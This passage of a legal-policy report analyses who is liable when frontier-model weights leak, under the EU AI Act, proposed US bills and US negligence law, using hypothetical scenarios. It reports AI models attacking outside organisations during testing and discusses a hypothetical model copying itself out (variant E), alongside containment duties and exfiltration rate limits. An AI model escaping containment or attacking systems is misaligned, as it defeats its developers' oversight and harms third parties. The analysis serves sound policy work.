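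Marlow can still make a reasonable argument from the exemption's purpose. If criminals can already download a better model, stealing Marlow's adds little danger, whether the better one was released deliberately or stolen. But a leaked copy is a poor basis for comparison. Nobody has finished testing Fernhill's model, so Marlow cannot know that its own is weaker in every area that matters, such as biology, without downloading and running stolen files. The leaked copy may also be incomplete or compressed. A leak should therefore count in Marlow's favor at most when the full model will remain available and has been shown to be stronger in every dangerous area, and the safer reading is that a leak never counts.

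Marlow would be taking a risk even if its reading of the code were accepted, because Article 55 contains no download exemption. A company with no security would struggle to argue that its protection was adequate just because a rival's weights had been stolen. The AI Office could remove the doubt by limiting both sentences to weights published by their developer or with its consent. Until then, a company that relied on the code's literal wording would at least have a decent argument for a lower fine.

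### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and order a recall. A recall would achieve little after a leak, since the people with copies are not customers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

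0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

If Fernhill had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million, compared with New York's $1 million for a first violation. Article 101 allows these fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, so a careful victim of theft should not be fined even if a court unexpectedly held that a theft places a model on the market.

The AI Office unit that holds the new powers has only 36 people, according to The Next Web. Its first test came almost immediately, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied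 documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

These are still requests, not findings. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

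Neither case is known to involve leaked weights, but both raise Fernhill's question about Article 2(8). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have doubted that the Act covers them, because both happened during testing. More than a year earlier, *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had described lawyers puzzling over how far the Act applies to development.

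The Act defines real-world testing, which the exemption does not cover, as a temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory to gather data. The Commission might argue that a test became real-world testing once a model attacked live systems, but the definition describes a planned trial better than an escape. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models came from the same training runs as products already on sale, or if the incidents exposed faults in safeguards that also protect those products.

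If the Commission wins on the broad point, Fernhill will have to provide adequate security from the start of training, and variants B, C and E could each lead to a large fine even if the leak isn't classed as a release. If the Commission wins only because the models were versions of products on sale, the ruling won't affect Fernhill, whose model was entirely new. If it loses on Article 2(8), the theft of an unmarketed model will fall largely outside the AI Act, however poorly the developer protected it.

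## US federal proposals for testing or approval before release

The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI notes. Under New York's amended Act, a developer could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed it. The main federal bills of 2026 would let the government block such a release, and one would require approval before release.

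A leak matters more under a law that requires testing or approval before release, because it can give strangers a model that the government has not yet approved or has refused to approve. If Fernhill could lawfully have published its model the next week anyway, a theft mostly deprives the public of a report.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three leading bills in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce to oversee evaluations of advanced models. They differ over who does the testing and who decides:

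| Bill | Sponsors | Who examines the model | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the company | The developer, if the model meets federal standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
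| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve the model first |

None of these proposals is law. The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Trahan released her revision in November without the bill's former co-leader, the Republican Jay Obernolte. Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

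### Theft under the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deploying as making "a frontier model available in interstate or foreign commerce to a third party" to use, alter or copy. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. The definition is nearly the same as New York's amended one and leads to the same answers. Variant A is not a deployment, variant C probably isn't, and variant F is one if the government can prove the plan.

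The commerce phrase would help Fernhill less than the EU's commercial activity requirement does. Congress uses the phrase to mark the limits of its own power, and American courts read it broadly enough to cover many unpaid transfers.

The bill's definition of "substantial modification" also supports reading "release" as something a developer chooses to do. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a model with such a modification, and one of the bill's examples is "releasing a model weight". The other examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability and adding a feature, both of which a developer chooses to do. If a theft counted as releasing weights, even the owner of a fully tested model would face the same impossible reporting deadline as in New York.

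The definition of covered models is a bigger problem. A frontier model must be a "foundation model", and a foundation model must be one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Because its model has no customers, Fernhill could argue that nobody had made the model available or used it before the leak, so the duties to protect its weights had not begun. The thieves would weaken this argument by posting the file, because the definition does not specify who has to make the model available.

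A court should reject the argument that the bill covers only models on sale, because the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model, and it regulates development and internal use. Adding the word "developed" to the definition would remove any doubt.

#### Guarding weights and reporting their loss

If Fernhill has spent more than $1 billion on AI over the past three years and had revenue above $50 million in the same period, it is a "large frontier developer" under the bill and must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The June draft that preceded the bill set the revenue threshold at $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The lower threshold would cover some young companies that New York's penalties leave out, but not a company with no revenue.

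The framework must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". New York lets the developer choose how much security to promise. Under the federal bill, the regulator would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including for cybersecurity. If those requirements were demanding, Fernhill could no longer protect itself by promising very little.

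However, "nonpublic" is a poor choice of word, because stolen weights are no longer nonpublic once thousands of people have downloaded them. Fernhill could claim that its duty to guard that version ended with the leak, much as it could under the EU code. New York's law instead protects "unreleased" weights, and stolen weights are still unreleased if release requires the developer's decision.

The reporting rule is the bill's clearest improvement on the state laws. A "critical safety incident" includes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, even if nobody has been hurt. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. In variants A and C, Fernhill would therefore have to warn the government while the copies were still spreading. The stranger's access in variant C was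 "unauthorized" in the natural meaning of the word, because Fernhill had never authorized it, though Fernhill might argue that nobody needs authorization to open a public folder.

In variant F, as in New York, the managers could avoid the reporting duty only by admitting to a deployment without a transparency report.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues is a separate violation. The government does not have to show harm. If Fernhill's framework promised access controls and the folder in variant C stood open for 20 days, the limit would be:

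20 days × $1 million = $20 million

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. A late report would add as much as another $1 million a day. In variant A, Fernhill would owe nothing if it had followed an adequate framework and reported on time.

Because the penalty accrues daily, the meaning of "deploy" matters more than it does in New York. If a leak counted as a deployment, Fernhill would be in breach every day it lacked a transparency report. It could stop further penalties by publishing one, but the report must include the results of the risk assessments conducted under its framework, and the results on biological weapons do not exist yet. A rushed report might technically comply but give the public almost no information.

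#### Models that get out and assessors who let them out

In variant E, the model copies itself, which is an exfiltration and arguably also a "loss of control", so Fernhill must report it. The security clause also applies, because it covers any unauthorized transfer, whoever or whatever makes it. But the July bill has no separate duty to contain a model under test. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted to add one after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such a duty would address variant E better than a new definition of release, because it would apply before anything escaped.

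According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. A developer whose framework has to cover that risk will have more to test, and probably more time in which an unfinished model could leak.

Outside testing also creates new places from which weights can leak. The July bill would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation could demand access to the company's systems, subject to reasonable security rules. If it lost a copy of the weights, the case would resemble variant D. Handing over the weights would not itself be a deployment, because the purpose was evaluation.

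The bill would make a licensed assessor immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed becomes real, except for death or serious injury caused by the assessor's wilful misconduct. It sets the threshold for catastrophe where New York does, at mass casualties or enormous damage. The result is rather perverse, because an assessor that carelessly lost the weights could be sued over a small fraud but not over a massacre. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop assessors from being sued over honest mistakes in their assessments. An exception for careless handling of weights would leave that protection intact.

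### Emergency orders

The July bill does not require developers to get permission for an ordinary release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the bill left companies to weigh the costs and benefits themselves, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky models. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, summarises the bill's emergency power as authority for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a developer's work. The bill's text allows this when development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

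After a leak, such an order would reach very few people, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A student who downloaded Fernhill's weights from a file-sharing network is not acting in concert with Fernhill. The order would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model, but only those held by people it binds. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, who chairs one of the two committees that received the bill, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A switch on the developer's servers would not stop leaked copies running elsewhere.

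An order would be more useful before a leak. The Secretary could make continued development conditional on security measures, such as encrypting the weights. If Fernhill ignored that condition and the weights leaked, it would have violated the order regardless of what "deploy" means, and would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But the power covers development, deployment and internal use, not storage, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes storage. A finished model sitting unused on a badly guarded server might therefore not be covered.

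If the order instead forbade only deployment, variants A and C would have the same results as under the bill's definition of "deployment". In variant F, managers who deliberately arranged the leak could go to prison for up to ten years, because the bill punishes anyone who wilfully procures a violation.

### Testing and approval under SAFE and MONITOR

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would require government evaluators to test a model before the company deployed it internally or externally. Under this rule, as under SB 1047, Fernhill could be in breach before any leak if its engineers were already using the model at work.

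If nobody had used the model, the outcome would depend on how SAFE defines external deployment. A definition like FRONTIER's would produce the same results as that bill. A definition based on whether outsiders could obtain the model would cover variants A, C and F, and Fernhill could be in breach because the government's evaluators had not finished. This would be harsh, because a developer has less control over federal evaluators than over its own staff.

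The tests may not be quick either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist. SAFE's evaluators would face much the same difficulty. Until they agreed on how to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, the leaked weights of any new model would be untested in that respect.

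SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits variant E best, especially if the escaped model went on to attack another company. It fits variant A badly when a criminal uses the stolen copy to carry out a planned attack. The criminal intended that attack but Fernhill did not, and it is unclear from the word "unintended" whose intention counts.

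MONITOR would go furthest on release, because it would require developers to get approval for each advanced model. Whether a leak breaks that rule depends on whom the rule binds. If it forbids developers to release unapproved models, courts will probably read it as they would a testing mandate and excuse a developer whose model was stolen. If it forbids anyone to distribute unapproved models, the thieves and the people who pass the file on will be in breach. Prosecutors could then charge them, but the theft would still not be Fernhill's act.

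An approval requirement also gives a company a much stronger reason to stage a leak than a disclosure law does. A disclosure law lets managers release a model once they publish their report, whereas managers who expect a refusal under MONITOR have no lawful way to release it. Most companies would gain little from giving away a model they hoped to sell, but one that wanted outside programmers to adopt and improve its technology might be tempted to leak it. Proving variant F would therefore matter more under an approval law.

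A company might not violate an approval rule even if its most dangerous model leaks. If the government refuses to approve a model because it is too dangerous, and thieves then steal the weights, the company has still obeyed the refusal. Only a duty to guard the weights could make it answerable for poor security. An approval law needs such a duty more than a disclosure law does, because companies that are refused approval still hold models that the government has found too dangerous to release.

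A separate Senate draft might include a similar provision. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies as well as the power to block models. If the final wording covered the storage of models as well as their design and sale, the duty could apply to the open folder in variant C whether or not the leak counted as a release. The outcome in variant A would then depend on what a careful developer would have done.

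The September and July drafts would both have overridden state laws, and the July draft would have overridden New York's rule on reporting stolen weights. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

### What applied in December 2026

In practice, the federal government's influence over releases came from the White House. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the administration had focused on winning the AI race against China and removing rules it saw as obstacles. During 2026 it moved somewhat towards oversight. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

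Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. If that is right, large developers already wait for the government's agreement before releasing a model. But this informal practice does not make it an offence to release a model without approval, and Congress has not passed a law requiring the auditors either. A developer that missed the deadline would risk its relationship with the government, which may matter a great deal to a company that wants federal contracts.

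Neither the reviews nor the deadline is known to require companies to protect model weights. A good auditor might well examine how a company stores them, since a theft would defeat most other safeguards. The company would also have to control the auditor's access, or it could create another variant D while trying to satisfy the task force.

If Fernhill's weights had leaked in December 2026, Fernhill would not have violated a federal testing mandate in any of the six variants, because none existed. Even if Congress had acted quickly, most of the proposed requirements would not have taken effect soon. The framework duty in the July FRONTIER Act would begin at least a year after enactment. Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

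## Reasonable protection and who pays for harm done with leaked weights

In the United States, someone injured by a criminal who used leaked weights can sue the developer for negligence without relying on a testing law. They would argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main law governing advanced AI until legislatures pass stronger rules. What counts as reasonable care depends partly on how well anyone can protect a file of weights.

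### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the best-known scale. The report draws on published evidence and interviews with security and AI experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures it adds |
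|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers trying many targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
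| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Such a company could keep out most opportunistic hackers and still lose its weights if an employee posts them, as in variant B. The EU code's benchmark group of professional hackers best matches SL3.

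In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Engineers have since begun writing down its requirements, and a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In a lawsuit over variant A, in which a foreign state's hackers take the weights, each side could therefore find a respectable expert to support it.

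Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a developer meets. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures for anyone to verify their claims or establish liability after harm. The little evidence available is mixed. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, although the speaker expected this to end. That practice falls short even of SL2. Ramakrishnan, however, cites a report that OpenAI staff delivered the weights of its o3 model to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. A company that can do this for one customer would struggle to argue that careful handling is impractical.

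### A cap on outgoing data

A limit on how quickly data can leave, like the one in the EU code, protects very large models best because they take longest to copy. Suppose Fernhill's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the system that holds them can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days

The cap would still allow a lot of ordinary work, because text takes up little space. At about six bytes a word, 10 gigabytes holds roughly 1.7 billion words.

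The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. A cap suits a model like Fernhill's, which has no customers, much better than a service that answers millions of people a day. But even Fernhill may sometimes need to move the whole model to another data centre, and an intruder could exploit any exception that allows this.

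The 200 days are also an upper limit. If the thieves first quantize the weights from 16 bits each to 4, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and they can copy it out in 50 days. If the company keeps another copy on a system without a cap, they could take that one in an afternoon. The delay helps only if somebody notices the traffic. RAND warns that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, so a company that caps its output but never reads its logs could still lose the model.

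The cap shows that "nobody can stop a determined state" is an incomplete defence to a negligence claim. Even if Fernhill could not have kept the hackers out, it may have been able to catch them before they had the whole file.

### Whether a theft by a state shows carelessness

By itself, a theft by a state's hackers is weak evidence of carelessness. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. In a case about the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice likewise refused to treat a breach as proof of inadequate protection.

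Whether Fernhill took reasonable care depends more on how the attackers got in than on who they were. A state can use the same simple methods as an amateur, and it has little reason to use a secret technique on a company that left a password exposed. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. If foreign spies reached Fernhill's weights through a flaw like that, their resources would not excuse Fernhill. If they used a flaw that no defender knew about, got past several independent layers of defense and evaded competent monitoring, Fernhill probably took reasonable care.

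RAND's doubts about stopping state attackers mainly concern systems connected to the internet, which companies need to serve customers. Fernhill had no customers, so it could have kept the finished weights on an isolated network while it tested them. This would have slowed its researchers, but a claimant could fairly ask why an untested model needed an internet connection.

A claimant might also argue that a company unable to protect a very dangerous model should not have built it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts in negligence cases regularly consider whether a product is too risky to make or release even with every available precaution. Extending this reasoning to storage seems logical, but few judges would want to decide on those grounds whether a company may train a model. They are more likely to accept a narrower complaint, such as that Fernhill could have waited to finish training until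 its storage was ready.

### Duty: whom the developer must protect

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused actual damage. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), considers both developers whose models inflict large-scale harm and developers whose models other people use to inflict it. Most claims over leaked weights involve harm inflicted by other people, and duty is often the hardest part to prove because courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for a stranger's crimes.

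The most helpful precedent comes from the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which someone mailed letters containing the bacteria to several US addresses. Robert Stevens, who worked for a Florida publisher, inhaled the bacteria and died. His widow claimed that the anthrax came from either a US Army laboratory or a private one, that both had guarded it badly, and that samples had been going missing from the Army laboratory since 1992. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

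In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida ruled for Stevens, a widow, by four votes to one, holding that a laboratory handling extremely dangerous materials owes the general public reasonable care to prevent their theft and spread. The duty grows with the risk, and the court stressed that people could hardly protect themselves once the anthrax was loose. It also rejected the argument that the laboratories had merely failed to act, because choosing to work with anthrax had created a new danger.

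Much of this applies to weights, since Fernhill created the model and the public cannot protect itself by avoiding Fernhill's products. But everyone knew anthrax was deadly, whereas Fernhill's model may turn out to be useless for weapons. The ruling also settled only whether the widow could sue, and left carelessness and causation for trial. Florida courts do not treat every stolen object like anthrax, either. An appeals court there ruled for a car dealership after somebody stole one of its cars and injured another person.

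Ramakrishnan applies negligence law to a case like variant B, in which a developer guards its model poorly against insiders and one of them steals it and uses it to kill many people. American product liability law does not apply, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything, but negligence law does. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant from liability when a third party's crime caused the harm, but Ramakrishnan finds that they often do not when someone has stolen a dangerous item and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. The same reasoning covers variant D if Fernhill failed to check the researcher's reliability before sending the weights.

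### Breach: what a careful developer would have done

To prove a breach, the claimant must identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, and could draw candidates from RAND's levels. Fernhill would answer that RAND itself describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A court could accept that and still ask why a company with one of the world's most capable models lacked a protection that experts recommend against ordinary criminals.

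Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a control costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 1%, and that a leak would do $500 million of damage on average:

(0.04 − 0.01) × $500 million = $15 million

Leaving out the control looks careless because it saves $3 million but adds $15 million of expected harm. Real figures are much less certain, especially for an untested model, because nobody has run the tests that would show how much damage it could do. Fernhill should not benefit from that uncertainty. RAND suggests that developers could by default strongly protect possibly risky models that nobody has assessed yet, and a court might reasonably expect this of a developer that has not finished testing.

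Variant C would be the easiest breach to prove, since closing an open storage folder takes almost no effort. In variant B, the claimant would point to the SL3 software that lets staff use weights without copying them. Variant F involves more than carelessness. When managers knowingly expose the public to a serious danger, courts may award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

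In variant E, where the model copies itself out, the claimant may be unable to say what Fernhill did wrong, because Fernhill's own engineers may not know. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model's behavior is closely analogous to a crime, courts should let a jury infer carelessness without further proof. A model that breaks out and attacks another company would fit this proposed rule. The rule would not help claimants in variants A to C, where people took or exposed the weights and the model did nothing.

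A lawsuit can at least reduce the secrecy that Kierans and colleagues describe. In the United States, a claimant whose case reaches discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, can demand internal documents, including access logs.

### Causation: connecting the leak with the injury

The claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened without Fernhill's carelessness. For leaked weights, this involves proving that the criminal used Fernhill's model, that a freely available model would not have worked just as well, and that better security would have prevented the leak.

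The first is often the hardest. When criminals use a model on its developer's servers, the server logs may record what they asked. Ramakrishnan points out that after a cyberattack with an open-weight model, the victims often cannot prove which model the attackers used. A leaked copy running on a stranger's computer is just as hard to trace. The criminal's machine might contain the evidence, but the police would have to find it.

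Judges sometimes lighten this burden. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Under this approach, strong proof that Fernhill left its folder open could make up for weaker proof that a closed folder would have prevented the harm. That proof would do much less to show that the attackers used Fernhill's model instead of somebody else's.

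Incomplete testing is a poor basis for a claim over a leak, and careless storage will usually be a stronger one. A claimant who blames the missing tests has to show that testing would have changed the outcome. Hackers who copied the weights during testing would have copied them even if the results had come in a week earlier. Tests could have made a difference if bad results would have led Fernhill to move the weights somewhere safer or to train the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

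#### Stolen cars

Even a careless developer will argue that the criminal's decision to misuse the weights broke the causal link between the leak and the injury. American courts have dealt with this argument for decades in cases about drivers who left their keys in cars that were then stolen.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, which a local traffic rule prohibited. Within two hours a stranger drove it away and ran somebody over. The court held the truck's owner liable. It reasoned that the rule existed because thieves drive dangerously, and that if conduct is careless because it creates a certain risk, the person responsible is not excused when that risk comes true. The court also thought it fairer for the person who created the risk to bear the loss than for an innocent victim to go without a remedy.

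The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). A thief took Mrs. Stanley's car from a San Francisco street, where she had left the key in the ignition, and hit a motorcyclist about fifteen minutes later. The court held that she owed the motorcyclist no duty. It reasoned that leaving the key created less risk than lending the car to a competent driver, which was lawful and would have made it certain that somebody drove it. The court suggested that it might have decided differently if she had left the car outside a school, where children might tamper with it.

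Fernhill could use the argument about lending if it could lawfully have published the same weights the following week. The argument fails if publishing them would itself have been careless. A car owner also has good reason to think that most drivers are competent. Fernhill had not finished finding out what its model could do, so it could not make a similar assumption about the model's potential users.

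#### Stolen guns

A gun is a closer match for a dangerous model, and courts in gun cases look closely at who had access. *Liability for Improper Gun Storage* describes *Jupin v. Kask*, which Massachusetts's highest court decided in 2006. Sharon Kask's partner kept his gun collection in her basement. She knew that his son had a history of violence, but the son had unsupervised access to the house. He took one of the guns and later killed a police officer with it. The court held that Kask owed a duty of care over how the guns were stored, particularly to people whom someone with regular access might hurt.

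The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *James Steinle v. United States* (2021). A thief stole a federal ranger's gun from the ranger's parked car, and four days later Kathryn Steinle was shot dead with it. Courthouse News quotes Judge Susan Graber's conclusion that the ranger's storage of the gun was too remote from her death to count as a legal cause. In another case about a stolen handgun, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire distinguished *Jupin* because *Jupin* involved a violent person with free access to the home.

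Variant B somewhat resembles *Jupin*, especially if Fernhill knew that the employee had threatened to post the weights. But the young man in *Jupin* took the gun and fired it himself, whereas Fernhill's employee only posted a file that somebody else misused. Variants A and C look more like *Steinle*, since Fernhill would know neither the thief nor the eventual attacker. The attack might also come months after the leak, once someone had found the model, removed its refusals and made a plan. The court in *Steinle* found a shooting four days after the theft of a gun too remote, so a court following it could easily reject such a claim.

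However, a stolen gun is in one place at a time, while thousands of people can hold the same weights. Suppose 5,000 people download Fernhill's model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for a serious crime, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will do so is:

1 − (0.9999)^5,000 ≈ 39%

At these odds, Fernhill would struggle to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable, whether in a negligence claim or under the intervening-actor clause in New York's June bill. The calculation doesn't fully overcome *Steinle*, because a court can still find a foreseeable harm too remote. Fernhill's position would be weakest after a cyberattack, because it may have learned of that danger from its own tests.

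### Damage: what the victim can recover

Last, the claimant must show actual loss, such as physical injury, death or damaged property. Financial loss without physical damage is harder to recover, and Ramakrishnan notes that this could complicate a claim by a bank customer whose money a hacker steals. The article proposes a wider duty that covers financial and emotional harm when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer, which would suit variant E better than a theft by people. Someone who only fears that strangers will misuse the weights would probably have no negligence claim, unlike a person whose house burns down because of an attack on the power grid.

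The criminal is also liable, and others who handled the file carelessly may be too, such as the researcher in variant D or a hosting company that lost the weights. A victim will often sue Fernhill because the criminal is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

### How breaking a statute helps the victim

In the District of Columbia, a traffic rule required drivers to lock their vehicles, and the court held that breaking a safety rule was negligence in itself. The truck's victim therefore did not have to show what a sensible driver would have done. Some states use a weaker version. Illinois's highest court treated breaking a similar rule as evidence of negligence that the owner could try to rebut.

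The meaning of "release" can therefore matter even where fines are small. New York's amended Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. If someone uses Fernhill's leaked model to shut down a chain of hospitals and does $80 million of damage, the victims' claims are far larger than the state's fine. The victims can use a court's finding that the leak was an unlawful release to prove carelessness, but if the court decides that the leak was not a release, they must prove carelessness some other way.

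Four obstacles limit this strategy:

- **The statute may rule it out.** San Francisco's rule on leaving keys in cars stated that it had no bearing on civil lawsuits, so the Californian court disregarded it. A legislature could say the same in an AI law.
- **The harm must be of the kind the law was meant to prevent.** According to *Reti v. Vaniska, Inc*, a New Jersey decision, this apparently explains why courts disagreed about cars with keys left inside. A law that requires tests for catastrophic risks might not help the victim of an ordinary fraud.
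- **The violation must have contributed to the harm.** The D.C. Circuit explained that the truck's owner would not have been liable for the unlocked ignition if the stranger had merely released the brake and let the truck roll downhill. If a stranger uses Fernhill's model for a cyberattack, Fernhill can argue that the missing tests, which concerned biological weapons, had nothing to do with it.
- **The law must set a usable standard.** New York requires large developers to follow their own security frameworks, but a court may hesitate to treat a company's promise like a rule written by the legislature. The broken promise would still be useful evidence, because Fernhill had itself described the precaution as part of its practice.

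Basing liability on a breach of a security duty avoids most of these problems. In variant C, Fernhill promised access controls but left the folder open, and strangers then did what access controls are supposed to prevent. This is similar to the case of the unlocked truck.

If every leak counted as a release, the rule in *Ross* could make the careful developer in variant A automatically negligent because a foreign state stole its weights, even though nobody could name a precaution it had missed. A court would probably avoid this strange result. The judges in *Ross* accepted that a safety rule need not apply in every emergency, and recalled that an old Bologna law against drawing blood in the streets did not make surgeons criminals. A simpler solution would be to read a testing mandate as covering only what the developer does. Victims of careless storage could still rely on the security duty.

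### Strict liability and the thief

Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove carelessness. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is a leading advocate of this approach for AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the argument, Weil argues that current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and because punitive damages are too hard to get. Weil would make developers strictly liable and make punitive damages more widely available.

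Part of the argument for strict liability is that a developer's fault can be hard to prove. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's worry that nobody can trace an injury through an opaque model to a particular failure by its developer. Victims of a leak face a similar problem, mostly because they can't see into the company's security. They don't know how the weights got out, and Fernhill may not know either. Strict liability would spare them from having to find out, though they would still have to prove that the criminal used Fernhill's weights.

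Fairness is another argument for making Fernhill pay. Fernhill chose to make the model and hoped to profit from it, while the people it endangered had no say and could take no precautions. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, an English court argued similarly in 1880 that an owner who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does. The law already holds people who keep wild animals or use explosives to a similar standard, and the anthrax victim's widow compared the bacteria to an escaped animal.

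American courts would probably resist extending the rule to leaked weights. They have generally applied strict liability to people who use very dangerous things, not to people who sell them, and the court in *Jupin* rejected it for stored guns. Ramakrishnan adds that the latest version of an influential summary of American tort law does not treat an activity in common use as abnormally dangerous, and that dangerous AI capabilities are likely to spread to many developers. It would also be hard to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough for strict liability. An untested model adds to the difficulty because nobody may know at the time of the leak whether strict liability should apply to it.

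Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would have to pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. For example, a developer liable for every misuse might make its model refuse to answer useful questions about medication doses. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from suppressing particular useful answers.

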